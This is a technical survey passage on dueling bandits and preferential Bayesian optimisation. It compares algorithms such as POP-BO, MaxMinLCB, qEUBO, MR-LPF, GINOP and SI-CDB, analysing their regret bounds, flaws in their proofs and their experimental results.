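Most other methods fix one action as a reference and then choose the challenger with the highest upper chance of beating it. Against A, that is B, with an upper chance of 0.55 (1 minus 0.45). Against B or C, it is A. The challenger is therefore usually a sensible choice, and the weakness lies in how the method picks the reference:

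- The kernel version of RUCB draws it at random from the actions that are still plausible. In the example it picks C a third of the time. On a large region most plausible actions are mediocre, so half of each pair is mediocre until the learner has excluded most of them.
- Doubler draws it from the actions of the previous epoch, so the reference always lags behind what the learner knows.
- MultiSBM uses an action from the previous round. If that was a failed experiment, the learner pays for it twice.
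- Information-directed sampling (IDS), which Kirschner and Krause adapted to duels in 2021, uses the action with the highest estimate. This takes no account of the error bar, so an action that has won its only two comparisons can become the reference.

IDS instead chooses its challenger by weighing the squared estimated regret of a comparison against the information it would give. In some rounds, it compares the reference with itself.

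### POP-BO: optimism against the previous action

Xu and colleagues' method, Principled Optimistic Preferential Bayesian Optimization (POP-BO), uses the likelihood-based set from the last section. Round t goes as follows.

1. The algorithm takes the action it chose in the previous round, x_(t-1), as the reference x'_t.
2. For each action x, it looks for the function g in the set that gives x the largest advantage over the reference, g(x) - g(x'_t).
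3. It chooses the action with the largest of these advantages as x_t.
4. It compares x_t with x'_t, refits the best function and updates the set.

For a fixed x, step 2 is a convex problem whose unknowns are the function's values at x and at the actions tried so far. Reusing the previous action reduces the number of unknowns, since t comparisons then involve t + 1 actions instead of 2t. For step 3, Xu and colleagues use a grid in few dimensions. Otherwise, they search over x and the function values together from several random starting points, which may miss the best action. On a 12-dimensional problem, a step took 18 seconds on a personal computer.

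The rule can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Someone who has just spent an hour in an office at 22 degrees can try 23 degrees next and compare it with their memory of 22, so each new comparison requires only one new temperature.

The regret bound follows from the optimism in steps 2 and 3. If the true f is in the set, the largest advantage found is at least f(x*) - f(x'_t), the true advantage of the best action. The shortfall of x_t is therefore at most the chosen function's overestimate of the advantage of x_t over the reference, which is limited by the error bar for that pair. Each action appears once as the new action and once as the reference, so counting the shortfalls of both changes the bound little. As explained in the last section, the typical error of these sets falls only as t^(-1/4). Summing this over T rounds gives a regret of order T^(3/4), or (gamma_T T)^(3/4)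 with the information gain included.

Xu and colleagues state their Matérn kernel bound only for very smooth utilities. In two dimensions, their condition requires nu > 6, which excludes the usual choices of 3/2 and 5/2.

When the search ends, the algorithm recommends the x_t from the round with the smallest error bar, because the error bar limits how much worse x_t can be than the best action. In Xu and colleagues' tests, recommending the maximiser of the fitted function worked better, but the convergence guarantee does not cover it.

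### MaxMinLCB: a leader and a follower

MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, chooses both actions together. It starts from the set of plausible maximisers, M_t, which contains each action whose upper chance of winning is at least one half against every other action. It then uses the lower confidence bound (LCB), the lower end of the range for x beating x':

LCB(x, x') = s(h_t(x, x')) - beta_t sigma_t(x, x').

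Choosing the pair is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, moves first and the other, the follower, responds. For each possible leader's choice x in M_t, the follower picks the x' in M_t that minimises LCB(x, x'). Anticipating this, the leader picks the x that makes this minimum largest. The lower bounds for the three restaurants are as follows.

| Leader | Against A | Against B | Against C | Follower's choice |
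|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | B |
| B | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |

The leader can secure 0.45 with A, 0.15 with B or 0.02 with C, so it picks A and the algorithm compares A with B. This pair has the lowest regret of the three. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which maximising the upper bound and choosing the most uncertain pair each lead to a worse pair.

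The lower bound is pessimistic about the leader and therefore optimistic about the follower. One of the two actions must win, so the lowest plausible chance that A beats B is 1 minus the highest plausible chance that B beats A. The follower minimises the leader's lower bound, so it is the action with the highest plausible chance of beating the leader. RUCB picks its challenger by the same rule, but the choice of leader is new. The leader is the action for which the strongest challenger's highest plausible chance of winning is lowest. An action the learner has little information about has wide error bars, so it rarely becomes the leader but often becomes the follower.

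Suppose further comparisons reduce the error bar for A and B to ±0.14 while the estimates stay the same. The upper bound on B's chance of beating A is then 0.49, so B drops out of M_t and the next pair is A and C. Once C also drops out, only A remains and the algorithm compares it with itself.

A Stackelberg game can also describe how a language model proposes and revises its answers. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) develops this idea, which a later section covers.

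### A guarantee that does not depend on the leader

Pásztor and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 - delta, the regret of MaxMinLCB is at most

(8 + 2 kappa) / sqrt(log(1 + 4/(lambda kappa))) × beta_T × sqrt(gamma_T T)

for all T. Since beta_T grows as sqrt(gamma_T), this is of order gamma_T sqrt(T). Four steps are enough to derive it. Write w for the error bar of the compared pair, beta_t sigma_t(x_t, x'_t).

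1. If the error bars are correct, the best action x* is in M_t. The follower is the strongest challenger, so the chance that x* beats the leader is at most 1 - LCB(x_t, x'_t).
2. The leader is in M_t as well, so the upper end of its range against the follower is at least one half, and the lower end is at least 1/2 - 2w. The chance that x* beats the leader therefore exceeds one half by at most 2w.
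3. Both actions are plausible, so the range for the pair contains one half and their utilities differ by at most 2 kappa w. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so x* has at most kappa w/2 more chance of beating the follower than of beating the leader.
4. The regret of the round is therefore at most (2 + kappa/4) w. The squares of the sigma_t add up to at most a constant times gamma_T, which limits the sum of the error bars.

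The published proof takes a different route and contains an error. It relies on the claim that the error bar between the leader and the best action is never wider than the one between the leader and the follower. This is false in the restaurant example if C is the best, which the ranges allow. The error bar between the leader A and C is then 0.25, while the one between A and the follower B is only 0.20. One inequality in the proof is reversed. The theorem still holds because the four steps above prove it without this claim.

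Neither version of the proof uses the fact that the leader is chosen by maximisation. The guarantee would be the same for any leader in M_t, even one drawn at random, as in the kernel version of RUCB, so it gives no reason to think that MaxMinLCB chooses its leader well. Pásztor and colleagues also prove bounds of similar order for the kernel versions of MaxInP and IDS. The bound for MaxInP has 4 in place of 8 + 2 kappa, which makes it about a seventh as large when kappa is 9.5.

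The theorem's bound is a very loose estimate of actual regret. With kappa = 9.5, B = lambda = 1, delta = 0.05 and gamma_T = 52, the earlier figure for a Matérn kernel in two dimensions, the bound is about 5.6 million after a million rounds. Actual regret must stay below 500,000, because the regret per round is always below one half. Kayal and colleagues point out that the bound grows with the square of kappa. They obtain a better bound with MR-LPF, covered in the next section, which works in rounds and compares the most uncertain pairs in each.

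Finding the pair is hard over a large region. On a grid of 100 actions, the computer can check all 10,000 ordered pairs, but a recipe with ten ingredients at ten levels each has 10^10 actions and 10^20 pairs. The follower's best response can also jump from one action to another as the leader changes, which is difficult for gradient-based methods. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that such nested problems are NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, although approximate solvers exist. Computing M_t also takes a lot of computation, because each action must be tested against all others. The experiments leave out the restriction to M_t, and Pásztor and colleagues only conjecture that the guarantee still holds without it.

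### Does the leader's choice help in practice?

Pásztor and colleagues gave six algorithms the same error bars to isolate the effect of the selection rule. They used the seven test functions from the last section, with the same grid of 100 actions, horizon of 2,000 and 20 random seeds. They tuned the penalty, the norm limit and the kernel separately for each algorithm. POP-BO and MultiSBM are the same algorithm when they share error bars, so the MultiSBM results also apply to POP-BO's selection rule, but not to POP-BO with its own confidence sets.

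The eighth problem uses Yelp reviews of 275 Philadelphia restaurants with at least 500 reviews each, and 20 users who had each reviewed at least 90 of the restaurants. An OpenAI language model converted each restaurant's reviews into 32 numbers, which serve as the restaurant's features. The utilities are each user's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and the learner searches for each user's favourite separately. These users' 2,563 reviews cover less than half of the 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, so Pásztor and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from those of other users. The sigmoid generated the answers to the comparisons, so no one was asked to compare two restaurants.

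The table gives the average probability regret with its standard error.

| Problem | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 101 ± 14 (RUCB) |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 106 ± 6 (RUCB) |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 44 ± 12 (Doubler) |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 72 ± 2 (Doubler) |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 141 ± 12 (IDS) |
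| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 132 ± 15 (IDS) |
| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 183 ± 11 (Doubler) |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 214 ± 22 (RUCB) |

MaxMinLCB has the lowest average on four of the eight problems in the table, so the table does not support Pásztor and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms the baselines". MultiSBM has the lowest average on the three smooth functions, Branin, Matyas (tied with RUCB) and Rosenbrock, and IDS has the lowest on Hölder.

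Most of the differences between MaxMinLCB and MultiSBM are also small compared with their standard errors. MaxMinLCB is clearly better on Ackley and Eggholder, and MultiSBM is better on Matyas. The differences on the other five problems, including Yelp, could easily be due to chance. Summed over all eight problems, MaxMinLCB's regret is 879 and MultiSBM's is 909, a difference of 3%.

Pásztor and colleagues' narrower claim, that their method is preferable on difficult functions with many local peaks and steep slopes, fits the data better. A plausible reason is that the previous action is more often a poor reference on such functions. But only two clear results support the narrower claim, and MultiSBM needs no nested search.

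The evidence against choosing the most uncertain pair is much stronger. MaxInP has the highest or joint-highest regret on seven of the eight problems, with 120 on Ackley and 409 on Yelp. Yet it has one of the best guarantees, so the size of these bounds is little help in choosing a rule.

### Keeping a posterior over utilities

A separate line of work, preferential Bayesian optimisation, starts from a Gaussian process prior over f and updates it after each answer. An *acquisition function* then scores every possible pair, and the learner compares the pair with the highest score. These methods suit problems where comparisons are hard to obtain and only the final recommendation matters.

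The early acquisition functions also fixed one of the two actions. In 2010, Eric Brochu and colleagues fixed the previously tried action with the highest expected utility and paired it with the action that had the largest expected improvement over it. Nielsen and colleagues, who fitted hearing aids in 2014, used the winner of the last comparison as the fixed action.

González and colleagues looked for the action with the highest Borda score, which they call the soft-Copeland score. One of their rules, dueling Thompson sampling, draws a set of preferences from the posterior and chooses the action that scores highest under them. Each score is an average over the whole region, which is too slow to compute beyond a few dimensions. González and colleagues did not prove a regret bound or convergence.

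Another difficulty is the shape of the posterior, which with Thurstone's bell-curve link is a lopsided distribution called a *skew Gaussian process*. In 2023, Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama proposed a practical way to use it. According to Xu and colleagues, the method draws one set of utilities for the past actions that agrees with the recorded answers, then applies an ordinary Bayesian optimisation rule as if these utilities were measurements. This is fast, but Xu and colleagues found that it gets stuck at local peaks, which they attribute to relying too heavily on noisy answers. Kayal and colleagues list it among the heuristics that have no proven guarantees on regret or convergence.

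### The expected utility of the better option

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, derive an acquisition function from the decision the learner finally has to make. The name stands for the expected utility of the best option among the q options shown. For two options the score is

E[max(f(x), f(x'))],

where the expectation is over the posterior. If the expected utilities are m and m', with difference d = m - m', and the utility difference has standard deviation v, a Gaussian posterior gives

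m Phi(d/v) + m' Phi(-d/v) + v phi(d/v),

where phi is the standard bell curve and Phi its cumulative probability. The first two terms reward good actions and the last rewards uncertainty about which one is better.

Suppose the posterior means for the restaurants are again 0.6, 0 and -0.4. Let v be 0.8 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C, in the same proportions as the error bars above. The scores are then 0.70 for A and B, 0.68 for A and C, and 0.31 for B and C. Comparing A with itself scores 0.60, A's expected utility, which beats only pairs that are worse overall, such as B and C. The rule therefore chooses A and B, as MaxMinLCB does.

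If the answers contain no noise, choosing the pair with the highest score is optimal when only one comparison is left. After comparing x with x', the learner can recommend the winner, whose expected utility equals the pair's score. Recommending other actions, say a if x wins and b if x' wins, might do better, but comparing a with b would have a score at least as high as that plan's expected utility. No plan can therefore have a higher expected utility than the highest score. Computing the value of a last comparison directly is much slower because it requires finding the best recommendation after each possible answer, for every pair.

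The guarantee is weaker when answers are noisy. For the sigmoid and two options, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected utility after comparing the chosen pair is at most 0.28 below what the best pair would give without noise. In the example, this guarantees an expected utility of at least 0.70 - 0.28 = 0.42. The learner could get 0.60 by recommending A immediately, so the guarantee is not useful here, although A and B are a reasonable pair to compare.

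They also prove that the expected simple regret after n comparisons falls faster than 1/n, if the set of actions is finite and the prior and noise meet certain conditions. With the sigmoid, the conditions hold if any two utilities differ by at least some fixed amount. With a Gaussian process prior, the conditions hold if the better action always wins with the same probability, however small the gap in utility. Neither case covers the combination used in practice, a Gaussian process with the sigmoid, where two utilities can be arbitrarily close.

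The closest competitor, qEI, scores a pair by its expected improvement over the incumbent, the tried action with the highest expected utility. This works for direct measurements, where measuring an action again is pointless once its utility is well known. With comparisons it can fail completely. If the incumbent's utility is known precisely, including it in a pair adds little expected improvement, so qEI compares other actions with one another. These comparisons show which of the other actions is better, but not whether any of them beats the incumbent. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which qEI's simple regret never falls below a positive constant.

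The qEUBO experiments covered six problems with four to seven dimensions. Each algorithm ran for 150 comparisons after an initial set of random ones. One problem was to make an animation look like fire, with answers simulated by a model fitted to 100 human judgments of random animations. With two options per comparison, qEUBO had the lowest simple regret on every problem except the design of a car cab. Showing four options and asking for the best one reduced regret faster, though each answer contains more information than a choice between two. Choosing the next query took 7 to 12 seconds, which is slow for a search engine but acceptable for a designer.

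### POP-BO against the Bayesian rules

Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with dueling Thompson sampling, the skew Gaussian process method and qEUBO. On 30 functions drawn from a Gaussian process, POP-BO had the lowest cumulative regret, and qEUBO's was more than 2.5 times as large. But qEUBO's final recommendations were slightly better than POP-BO's, unless POP-BO recommended the maximiser of its fitted function.

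The result on cumulative regret is not surprising, since qEUBO scores a pair by its better member. The score does not penalise a bad second option as long as it had some chance of being good. That suits a laboratory that only needs one recipe at the end, but not a restaurant guide whose customers eat both meals.

With 30 comparisons per run, POP-BO made the best recommendation on six of seven standard test functions, and qEUBO did on the seventh. The lead over the next-best method is clear on Beale and Levy13, and within or close to the random variation on the others. The standard deviations of dueling Thompson sampling and qEUBO are identical on five of the seven functions. That is very unlikely for two different methods, so one column probably contains a copying error.

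A more serious problem is how Xu and colleagues set the kernel's parameters. According to *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), their original implementation of POP-BO does this by hand for each function, using true function values. A user who sees only comparisons does not have these values, so the published results may overstate how well POP-BO would do in practice.

### What has changed since

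Recent work mostly extends these rules to new settings. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) combines the two-option version of qEUBO with a method for problems where some designs are not allowed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies preferential Bayesian optimisation to methods for tuning language models and describes rules that pick the pair expected to reveal the most about f.

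*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* addresses problems where producing an option, such as a cake, takes much more work than comparing two existing ones. Its method can compare each new option with an earlier one, as POP-BO does, so that each comparison needs only one new option. It also accounts for people having no reliable preference between options when the difference is too small to notice.

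The test gave each method a budget of 30 cost units and repeated each run 30 times. On Branin, when production was much more expensive than comparison, reusing an earlier option gave an average regret of 0.015, against 0.024 for producing two new ones. When comparison was more expensive, reuse did worse, with 0.014 against 0.009. Results varied too much between runs for either difference to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense, because reusing an option restricts the choice of pairs and is worthwhile only if new options are expensive.

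## Do comparisons cost more samples than direct values?

When a learner can measure utilities directly but with noise, the best kernel algorithms have regret of order sqrt(gamma_T T), where gamma_T is the information gain. In 2024 the bounds for comparisons were larger, at kappa² gamma_T sqrt(T) for MaxMinLCB and (gamma_T T)^(3/4) for POP-BO. With a Matérn kernel, gamma_T grows as T^(d/(2 nu + d)), so each bound becomes a power of T. The table gives the exponents, ignoring logarithms and kappa.

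| Bound | d = 2, nu = 5/2 | d = 4, nu = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| gamma_T sqrt(T) (MaxMinLCB) | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| (gamma_T T)^(3/4) (POP-BO) | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| sqrt(gamma_T T) (direct values) | 0.64 | 0.79 |

A bound with an exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing. The exponent reaches 1 at d = 2 nu in the MaxMinLCB bound and already at d = nu in the POP-BO bound. With direct values, it is always below 1.

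The differences are also large in the smoother case. Dividing each bound by T gives the error of a final recommendation. To halve that error, a learner with direct values needs about 7 times as many rounds. The MaxMinLCB bound requires 25 times as many, and the POP-BO bound 268 million times as many. These are upper bounds, so they left open whether comparisons need this many rounds or the proofs were weak.

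### Comparing in rounds

Kayal and colleagues argue that the proofs were weak. Their algorithm, Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback (MR-LPF), adapts Li and Scarlett's 2022 method for direct values. It divides the T comparisons into a few long rounds.

1. It starts with every action on a list of survivors. The opening round has sqrt(T) comparisons, and each later round has sqrt(N T), where N is the length of the round before. The last round takes whatever is left.
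2. Within a round, it always compares the two survivors whose utility difference has the largest uncertainty sigma. It computes sigma only from the pairs already compared in that round.
3. At the end of the round, it fits the utility to that round's answers with the penalised logistic loss. It then removes every action whose upper chance of beating some other survivor is below one half.
4. It sets the old answers aside and starts the next round with no data.

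For a million comparisons, the rounds have about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 comparisons.

These lengths make every round after the opening one cost about the same. The algorithm always picks the most uncertain pair, and uncertainty never rises within a round. At the end of a round of length N, no surviving pair can therefore have a sigma above the average for the round, which is of order sqrt(gamma_T/N). Each survivor then falls short of the best action by at most about beta sqrt(gamma_T/N), where beta is the multiplier that turns sigma into an error bar. The next round has sqrt(N T) comparisons, so it adds regret of at most about

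sqrt(N T) × beta sqrt(gamma_T/N) = beta sqrt(gamma_T T).

N cancels out, and the opening round adds at most half its length to the total. The number of rounds grows only as log log T. If beta does not grow with gamma_T, the total has the same order as it does with direct values.

### Why the answers must not choose the questions

Whether beta can stay small depends on how the learner picks its pairs. The error in an estimated utility difference is roughly a weighted sum of the noise in the answers. If the learner fixes the pairs in advance, the weights don't depend on the noise, and the errors tend to cancel. If it picks pairs based on earlier answers, the weights can depend on the noise, and the errors may not cancel. For example, a learner that stops testing a restaurant after a few unlucky losses gets no further answers to correct its low estimate. The confidence sequence for MaxMinLCB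 has to hold however the learner reacts to earlier answers, which is why gamma_T appears in its beta.

In MR-LPF, the sigma that selects the pairs depends on which pairs the learner has compared but not on who won. Within a round, the choice of pairs is therefore independent of that round's answers. Survivors do depend on the answers in earlier rounds, which is why the algorithm discards those answers. For T comparisons in R rounds, Kayal and colleagues use

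beta = L [B + sqrt((kappa/lambda) log(2R × number of actions / delta))],

with L = 1/4 and the norm limit B as before. Gamma_T no longer appears.

Both examples use B = 2, lambda = 1, delta = 0.05, kappa = 9.5 and a million comparisons. For 100 actions in two dimensions and a Matérn kernel with nu = 5/2, the older beta is about 18 and the new one is 2.9. Much of this difference comes from a factor of 4 in the older proof that is unrelated to independence. But for ten ingredients at ten levels each, where gamma_T is about 10,000, the older beta is 220 and the new one is 4.6.

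The published proof has a gap at this point. Kayal and colleagues apply an inequality that requires the weights on the noise to be fixed. In least-squares regression, these weights depend only on the pairs, but with the logistic loss they also depend on the slope of the sigmoid between the true and the estimated utility differences. Because the estimate depends on the answers, the weights are not independent of the noise. The slopes hardly vary once the estimate is close to the truth, so the result may well hold for long rounds, perhaps with an extra term. The paper does not show this, and the improvement from gamma_T sqrt(T) to sqrt(gamma_T T) depends on it.

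### Where kappa goes

After the opening round, MR-LPF stops making the nearly certain comparisons that cause a large kappa. Two actions that both survive it each have an upper chance of at least one half against the other, so the true winning probability is within two error bars of one half. If two error bars come to at most 1/4, every surviving pair has a winning probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The slope of the sigmoid at a winning probability p is p(1 - p), which is then at least 3/16, and 1/slope is at most 5.3. Kayal and colleagues therefore replace kappa with 6 in all later rounds. (They apply the 6 to the estimated differences too, although they have shown only that the true ones are small.)

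The real kappa still applies in the opening round, which must be long enough to shrink the error bars that far. The theorem therefore holds only above a minimum T, which Kayal and colleagues define by an inequality without working out an example. With 100 actions, utility gaps of up to 2, B = 2, lambda = 1 and delta = 0.05, the opening round needs at least 55,000 comparisons, whatever the kernel. Its length is sqrt(T), so T must be at least 3 billion. With gaps of up to 10 and B = 10, the minimum T is about 10^23.

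The bound eliminates kappa only in the sense that kappa no longer multiplies the regret. Kappa now determines when the theorem starts to apply, though the algorithm may work well long before that.

The bound also contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. This term is small even for a long list, but a continuous region has infinitely many actions, so the bound as stated is infinite. The usual remedy is a grid fine enough that neighbouring points have almost the same utility, which adds a factor of about sqrt(d log T) to the regret. The algorithm is still impractical when there are many dimensions, because it has to search all pairs of remaining grid points for the most uncertain pair.

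### The fewest comparisons that could suffice

In 2017, Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved that with a Matérn kernel, no algorithm can get within epsilon of the best utility using fewer than about epsilon^(-(2 + d/nu)) direct measurements. Kayal and colleagues' theorem shows that their method needs about the same number of comparisons.

They also argue that comparisons cannot do better than this. Suppose a laboratory takes one noisy measurement of each of two actions and records only which reading was higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the records follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The laboratory could then run any dueling algorithm by taking two measurements per comparison, so a dueling algorithm must need at least half as many comparisons as the best direct algorithm needs measurements.

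Kayal and colleagues call this argument informal, because the 2017 bound assumes Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel noise. A formal proof seems achievable. If two candidate utility functions differ by D in the gap they assign to a pair, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions they predict for the answer is at most D²/8. One direct measurement of the gap, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, gives a divergence of exactly D²/8. So a comparison distinguishes the two candidates no better than that measurement does, and lower-bound proofs of this type rely on such a limit.

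Comparisons can need more samples than direct values even when both give the same rate. In the laboratory example, Fisher information measures how precisely the data can locate the difference in utility between two actions. It is 1/2 for the two readings together, while for the comparison it is the slope of the sigmoid at the utility gap. That slope is 1/4 when the actions are equally good, so recording only the winner loses half the information. At a gap of 5, only about 1/75 of the information remains. Comparisons therefore need only modestly more samples if the learner soon restricts itself to close pairs.

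All this assumes that the readings are as noisy as the comparisons. If an instrument could measure each utility with a standard deviation of 0.1, two readings would be as informative as 200 comparisons of equally good actions. Growth rates leave out constant factors like this one, but such factors would matter a great deal to someone choosing between a questionnaire and an instrument.

### One score for the pair

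Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove kappa from the leading term without dividing the search into rounds. Their algorithm is called GINOP, for Generic Informative Optimism. It keeps all the answers and uses the likelihood-based confidence set described earlier, built around the best-fitting function f^. In each round, it compares the pair with the highest value of

f^(x) + f^(x') + w(x, x'),

where w(x, x') is the width of the range of utility differences that functions in the set assign to the pair. The estimates favour good actions and w favours informative comparisons. Other methods first choose a leader or draw up a list of plausible winners, whereas GINOP chooses both actions in one step.

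Suppose the estimates for restaurants A, B and C are again 0.6, 0 and -0.4, and w is 0.8 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C. The scores for these pairs are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.8. Comparing A with itself scores 1.2, since w is zero for that pair, so GINOP compares A with B. It compares A with itself only when A's estimated lead over each other restaurant is at least as large as w for A and that restaurant. In that case, no function in the set gives another restaurant a higher value than A.

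This rule gives a simple limit on regret. If the true utility is in the set, the average shortfall of the two chosen actions is at most w(x, x'). To see why, replace x with the best action x*. The score cannot rise, so

f^(x*) - f^(x) ≤ w(x, x') - w(x*, x').

The same holds with x and x' exchanged. The true shortfall of x is at most its estimated shortfall plus w(x*, x), and likewise for x'. Adding the two bounds cancels every term containing w(x*, x) or w(x*, x') and leaves 2w(x, x'). The combined bound therefore does not depend on the uncertainty about the best action, even though the learner does not know which action is best.

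### Counting possible surprises

The remaining step is to bound the sum of the widths, which requires a measure of how long a learner can keep mispredicting new comparisons for a given class of functions. Russo and Van Roy introduced such a measure in 2013 and called it the *eluder dimension*. It is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, for each new comparison, some function in the class fits all the earlier ones well but is clearly wrong about the new one.

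In the example with food quality and price, comparing A with B measures only the weight of quality. A function with the wrong weight for price can fit that comparison perfectly and still be wrong about B and C. Once the learner has precisely measured the differences between A and B and between B and C, any function that fits both must be close to correct for A and C. The dimension is therefore about 2, the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor that depends on the precision.

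The ordinary eluder dimension treats all errors of the same size alike, and this is how kappa gets in. If the true gap is 10 and a function puts it at 8, it takes about 5,000 comparisons of this pair to build up one unit of log-likelihood against the function, so the sequence of surprises can be very long. The *locally sensitive eluder dimension* of Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiplies the squared error for the new pair by the slope of the sigmoid at the true gap. With q* the true difference, q the candidate's and s'(q*) the slope, a pair counts as a surprise if

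- the candidate's expected excess log-loss over the earlier pairs is at most epsilon² in total, and
- s'(q*) (q* - q)² for the new pair is more than epsilon².

The error of 2 at a gap of 10 then counts as only 0.0002, about as little as it affects the answers.

Only the proof requires the definition, but the algorithm uses the same weighting. For linear utilities, GINOP weights each comparison by the slope at its estimated gap, while MaxInP weights all comparisons equally. GINOP's weight is 1/4 when the estimated gap is 0 and 1/150 when it is 5.

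A last step connects the slope to regret. If both actions are close to the best, their utilities are close to each other and the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. In general it falls short of 1/4 by at most half the round's regret. Rounds with little regret are therefore informative, and only rounds with a lot of regret can involve foregone conclusions. Write N for the covering number of the class and D for its locally sensitive dimension. The regret is then of order

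sqrt(T D log N) + kappa D² log N.

Duels have an advantage here over ordinary bandits with yes-or-no payoffs. If the best product satisfies 99.9% of its customers, we learn very little about its exact utility by trying it again, because the answer is almost always yes. In a duel, the ideal comparison is between two near-best actions, where the answer is least predictable.

### Is the parity complete?

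For linear utilities with d features, D and log N both grow as d, apart from logarithms, so the bound becomes d sqrt(T) + kappa d³. The leading term matches a lower bound for duels that Li, Zhao and Gu proved in 2024, and is also the usual rate for linear utilities with direct values. The claim of Ben Yahmed and colleagues that preferences are "as statistically efficient" as direct rewards therefore holds here for long searches.

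With five features and gaps of up to 10, however, the kappa term is about 2.8 million and exceeds d sqrt(T) until T reaches 300 billion. The new bound is still a substantial improvement. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it drops below the trivial bound of 10T after about 280,000 comparisons, whereas the older bound of kappa d sqrt(T) needs 120 million.

With a kernel, parity is not complete. Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound both D and log N by the information gain, and their appendix gives the regret as

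gamma_T sqrt(T) + kappa gamma_T³.

The leading term no longer contains kappa, but it is larger than sqrt(gamma_T T) by a factor of sqrt(gamma_T). It matches the original 2010 guarantee for GP-UCB with direct values, which is not the best known. If the result of Kayal and colleagues holds, MR-LPF has the better rate.

The kappa term may be the larger one. In two dimensions with nu = 5/2, its factor gamma_T³ grows as T^0.86, faster than the leading term's T^0.79. In four dimensions with nu = 3/2, gamma_T³ grows as T^1.71, so the bound is useless. The appendix avoids these cases by assuming that nu is greater than 3d/2. Of the two usual choices, 3/2 and 5/2, only 5/2 meets this condition, and only in one dimension.

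Ben Yahmed and colleagues also seem to make a more basic error in the appendix. They bound D by an information gain whose lambda shrinks as 1/T², but then use the growth rate for a fixed lambda. For linear and squared-exponential kernels, this affects only constants and logarithms. For the Matérn kernel with nu = 5/2 in two dimensions, a lambda of 1/T² raises the growth of the information gain from T^0.29 to T^0.86, and even the leading term would then exceed T. Their proof would still work if lambda shrank more slowly, which should help, but they do not work out the resulting rate. Their general theorem and the linear result do not depend on this step.

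### A good opponent is also an informative one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, also aim to remove kappa for general classes of utility functions. They use "saturation" to mean that a gap is so large that the answer is nearly certain. Their setting has a finite list of actions, and the utilities may depend on a context, such as the customer, that changes from round to round.

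Their algorithm, SI-CDB, chooses the action a that is best under the best-fitting function f^. It then searches over all actions b and all functions g in the confidence set for the largest value of

f^(b) + 2 [(g(b) - g(a)) - (f^(b) - f^(a))].

The opponent b should therefore have a high estimated utility and an advantage over a that the estimate could understate by a lot. In the restaurant example, if g can raise B's advantage over A by 0.4 and C's by 0.5, B scores 0.8, while C and A itself each score 0.6. SI-CDB then compares A with B, as GINOP does.

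The coefficients 1 and 2 cancel the terms for the unknown best action, so the combined shortfall of both actions is at most the error of f^ for the gap between a and b plus twice the error of g for that gap. Zhang and colleagues then separate the rounds in which both errors are at most some threshold u from all others. In these rounds, the combined shortfall and the true gap are both at most 3u, so the sigmoid is steep and the answer informative. In the remaining rounds the sigmoid may be almost flat, but the proof limits their number.

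This also explains why a learner should care about the opponent even if only the action a matters in the end. Against a poor opponent, the result is predictable however good a is. Keeping the regret of both actions low keeps the comparisons informative.

For linear utilities between -B and B, Zhang and colleagues obtain regret of order

d sqrt(B T) + d² B² kappa²,

where kappa = 1/s'(2B). The leading term grows only as the square root of the range B. They credit Di and colleagues with an earlier algorithm for linear duels, from 2025, whose leading term was also free of kappa but grew as B^(3/2).

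The drawback is that the other term has a factor of kappa², where GINOP has kappa. With five features and B = 5, that term is about 3 × 10^11. Their regret adds the shortfalls of both actions, so the trivial bound is 20T, and the new bound improves on it only after about 15 billion comparisons. The size of this term may be partly an artefact of the proof, since the threshold u could be chosen differently. They work out only the linear case. Their general bound also has sqrt(T D log N) as its leading term, with a slightly different dimension D, so with a kernel it would probably have the same extra factor of sqrt(gamma_T) as GINOP.

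The two groups disagree about how to measure complexity. Zhang and colleagues build on the localised eluder dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues, who analyse the rounds after the estimate is close to the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this requires an estimate accurate for all actions, while Bakhtiari and colleagues count only the rounds in which it is inaccurate for the action played. An estimate could stay wrong about an action the learner never tries. The objection does not seem to apply to SI-CDB, whose proof sorts the rounds by the error for the pair compared.

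### Do the new algorithms perform better?

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB on five problems, averaging 60 runs for each. MR-LPF had lower average regret on all five. Three of the problems used random smooth utility functions on [0, 1], built with a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel, and each run had 300 comparisons. The other two used a one-dimensional Ackley function and the Yelp restaurant data, with 2,000 comparisons per run. MR-LPF's regret stays high during each round and drops when the round ends and the algorithm removes poor actions. In the longer runs, this happens after 45, 345 and 1,120 comparisons.

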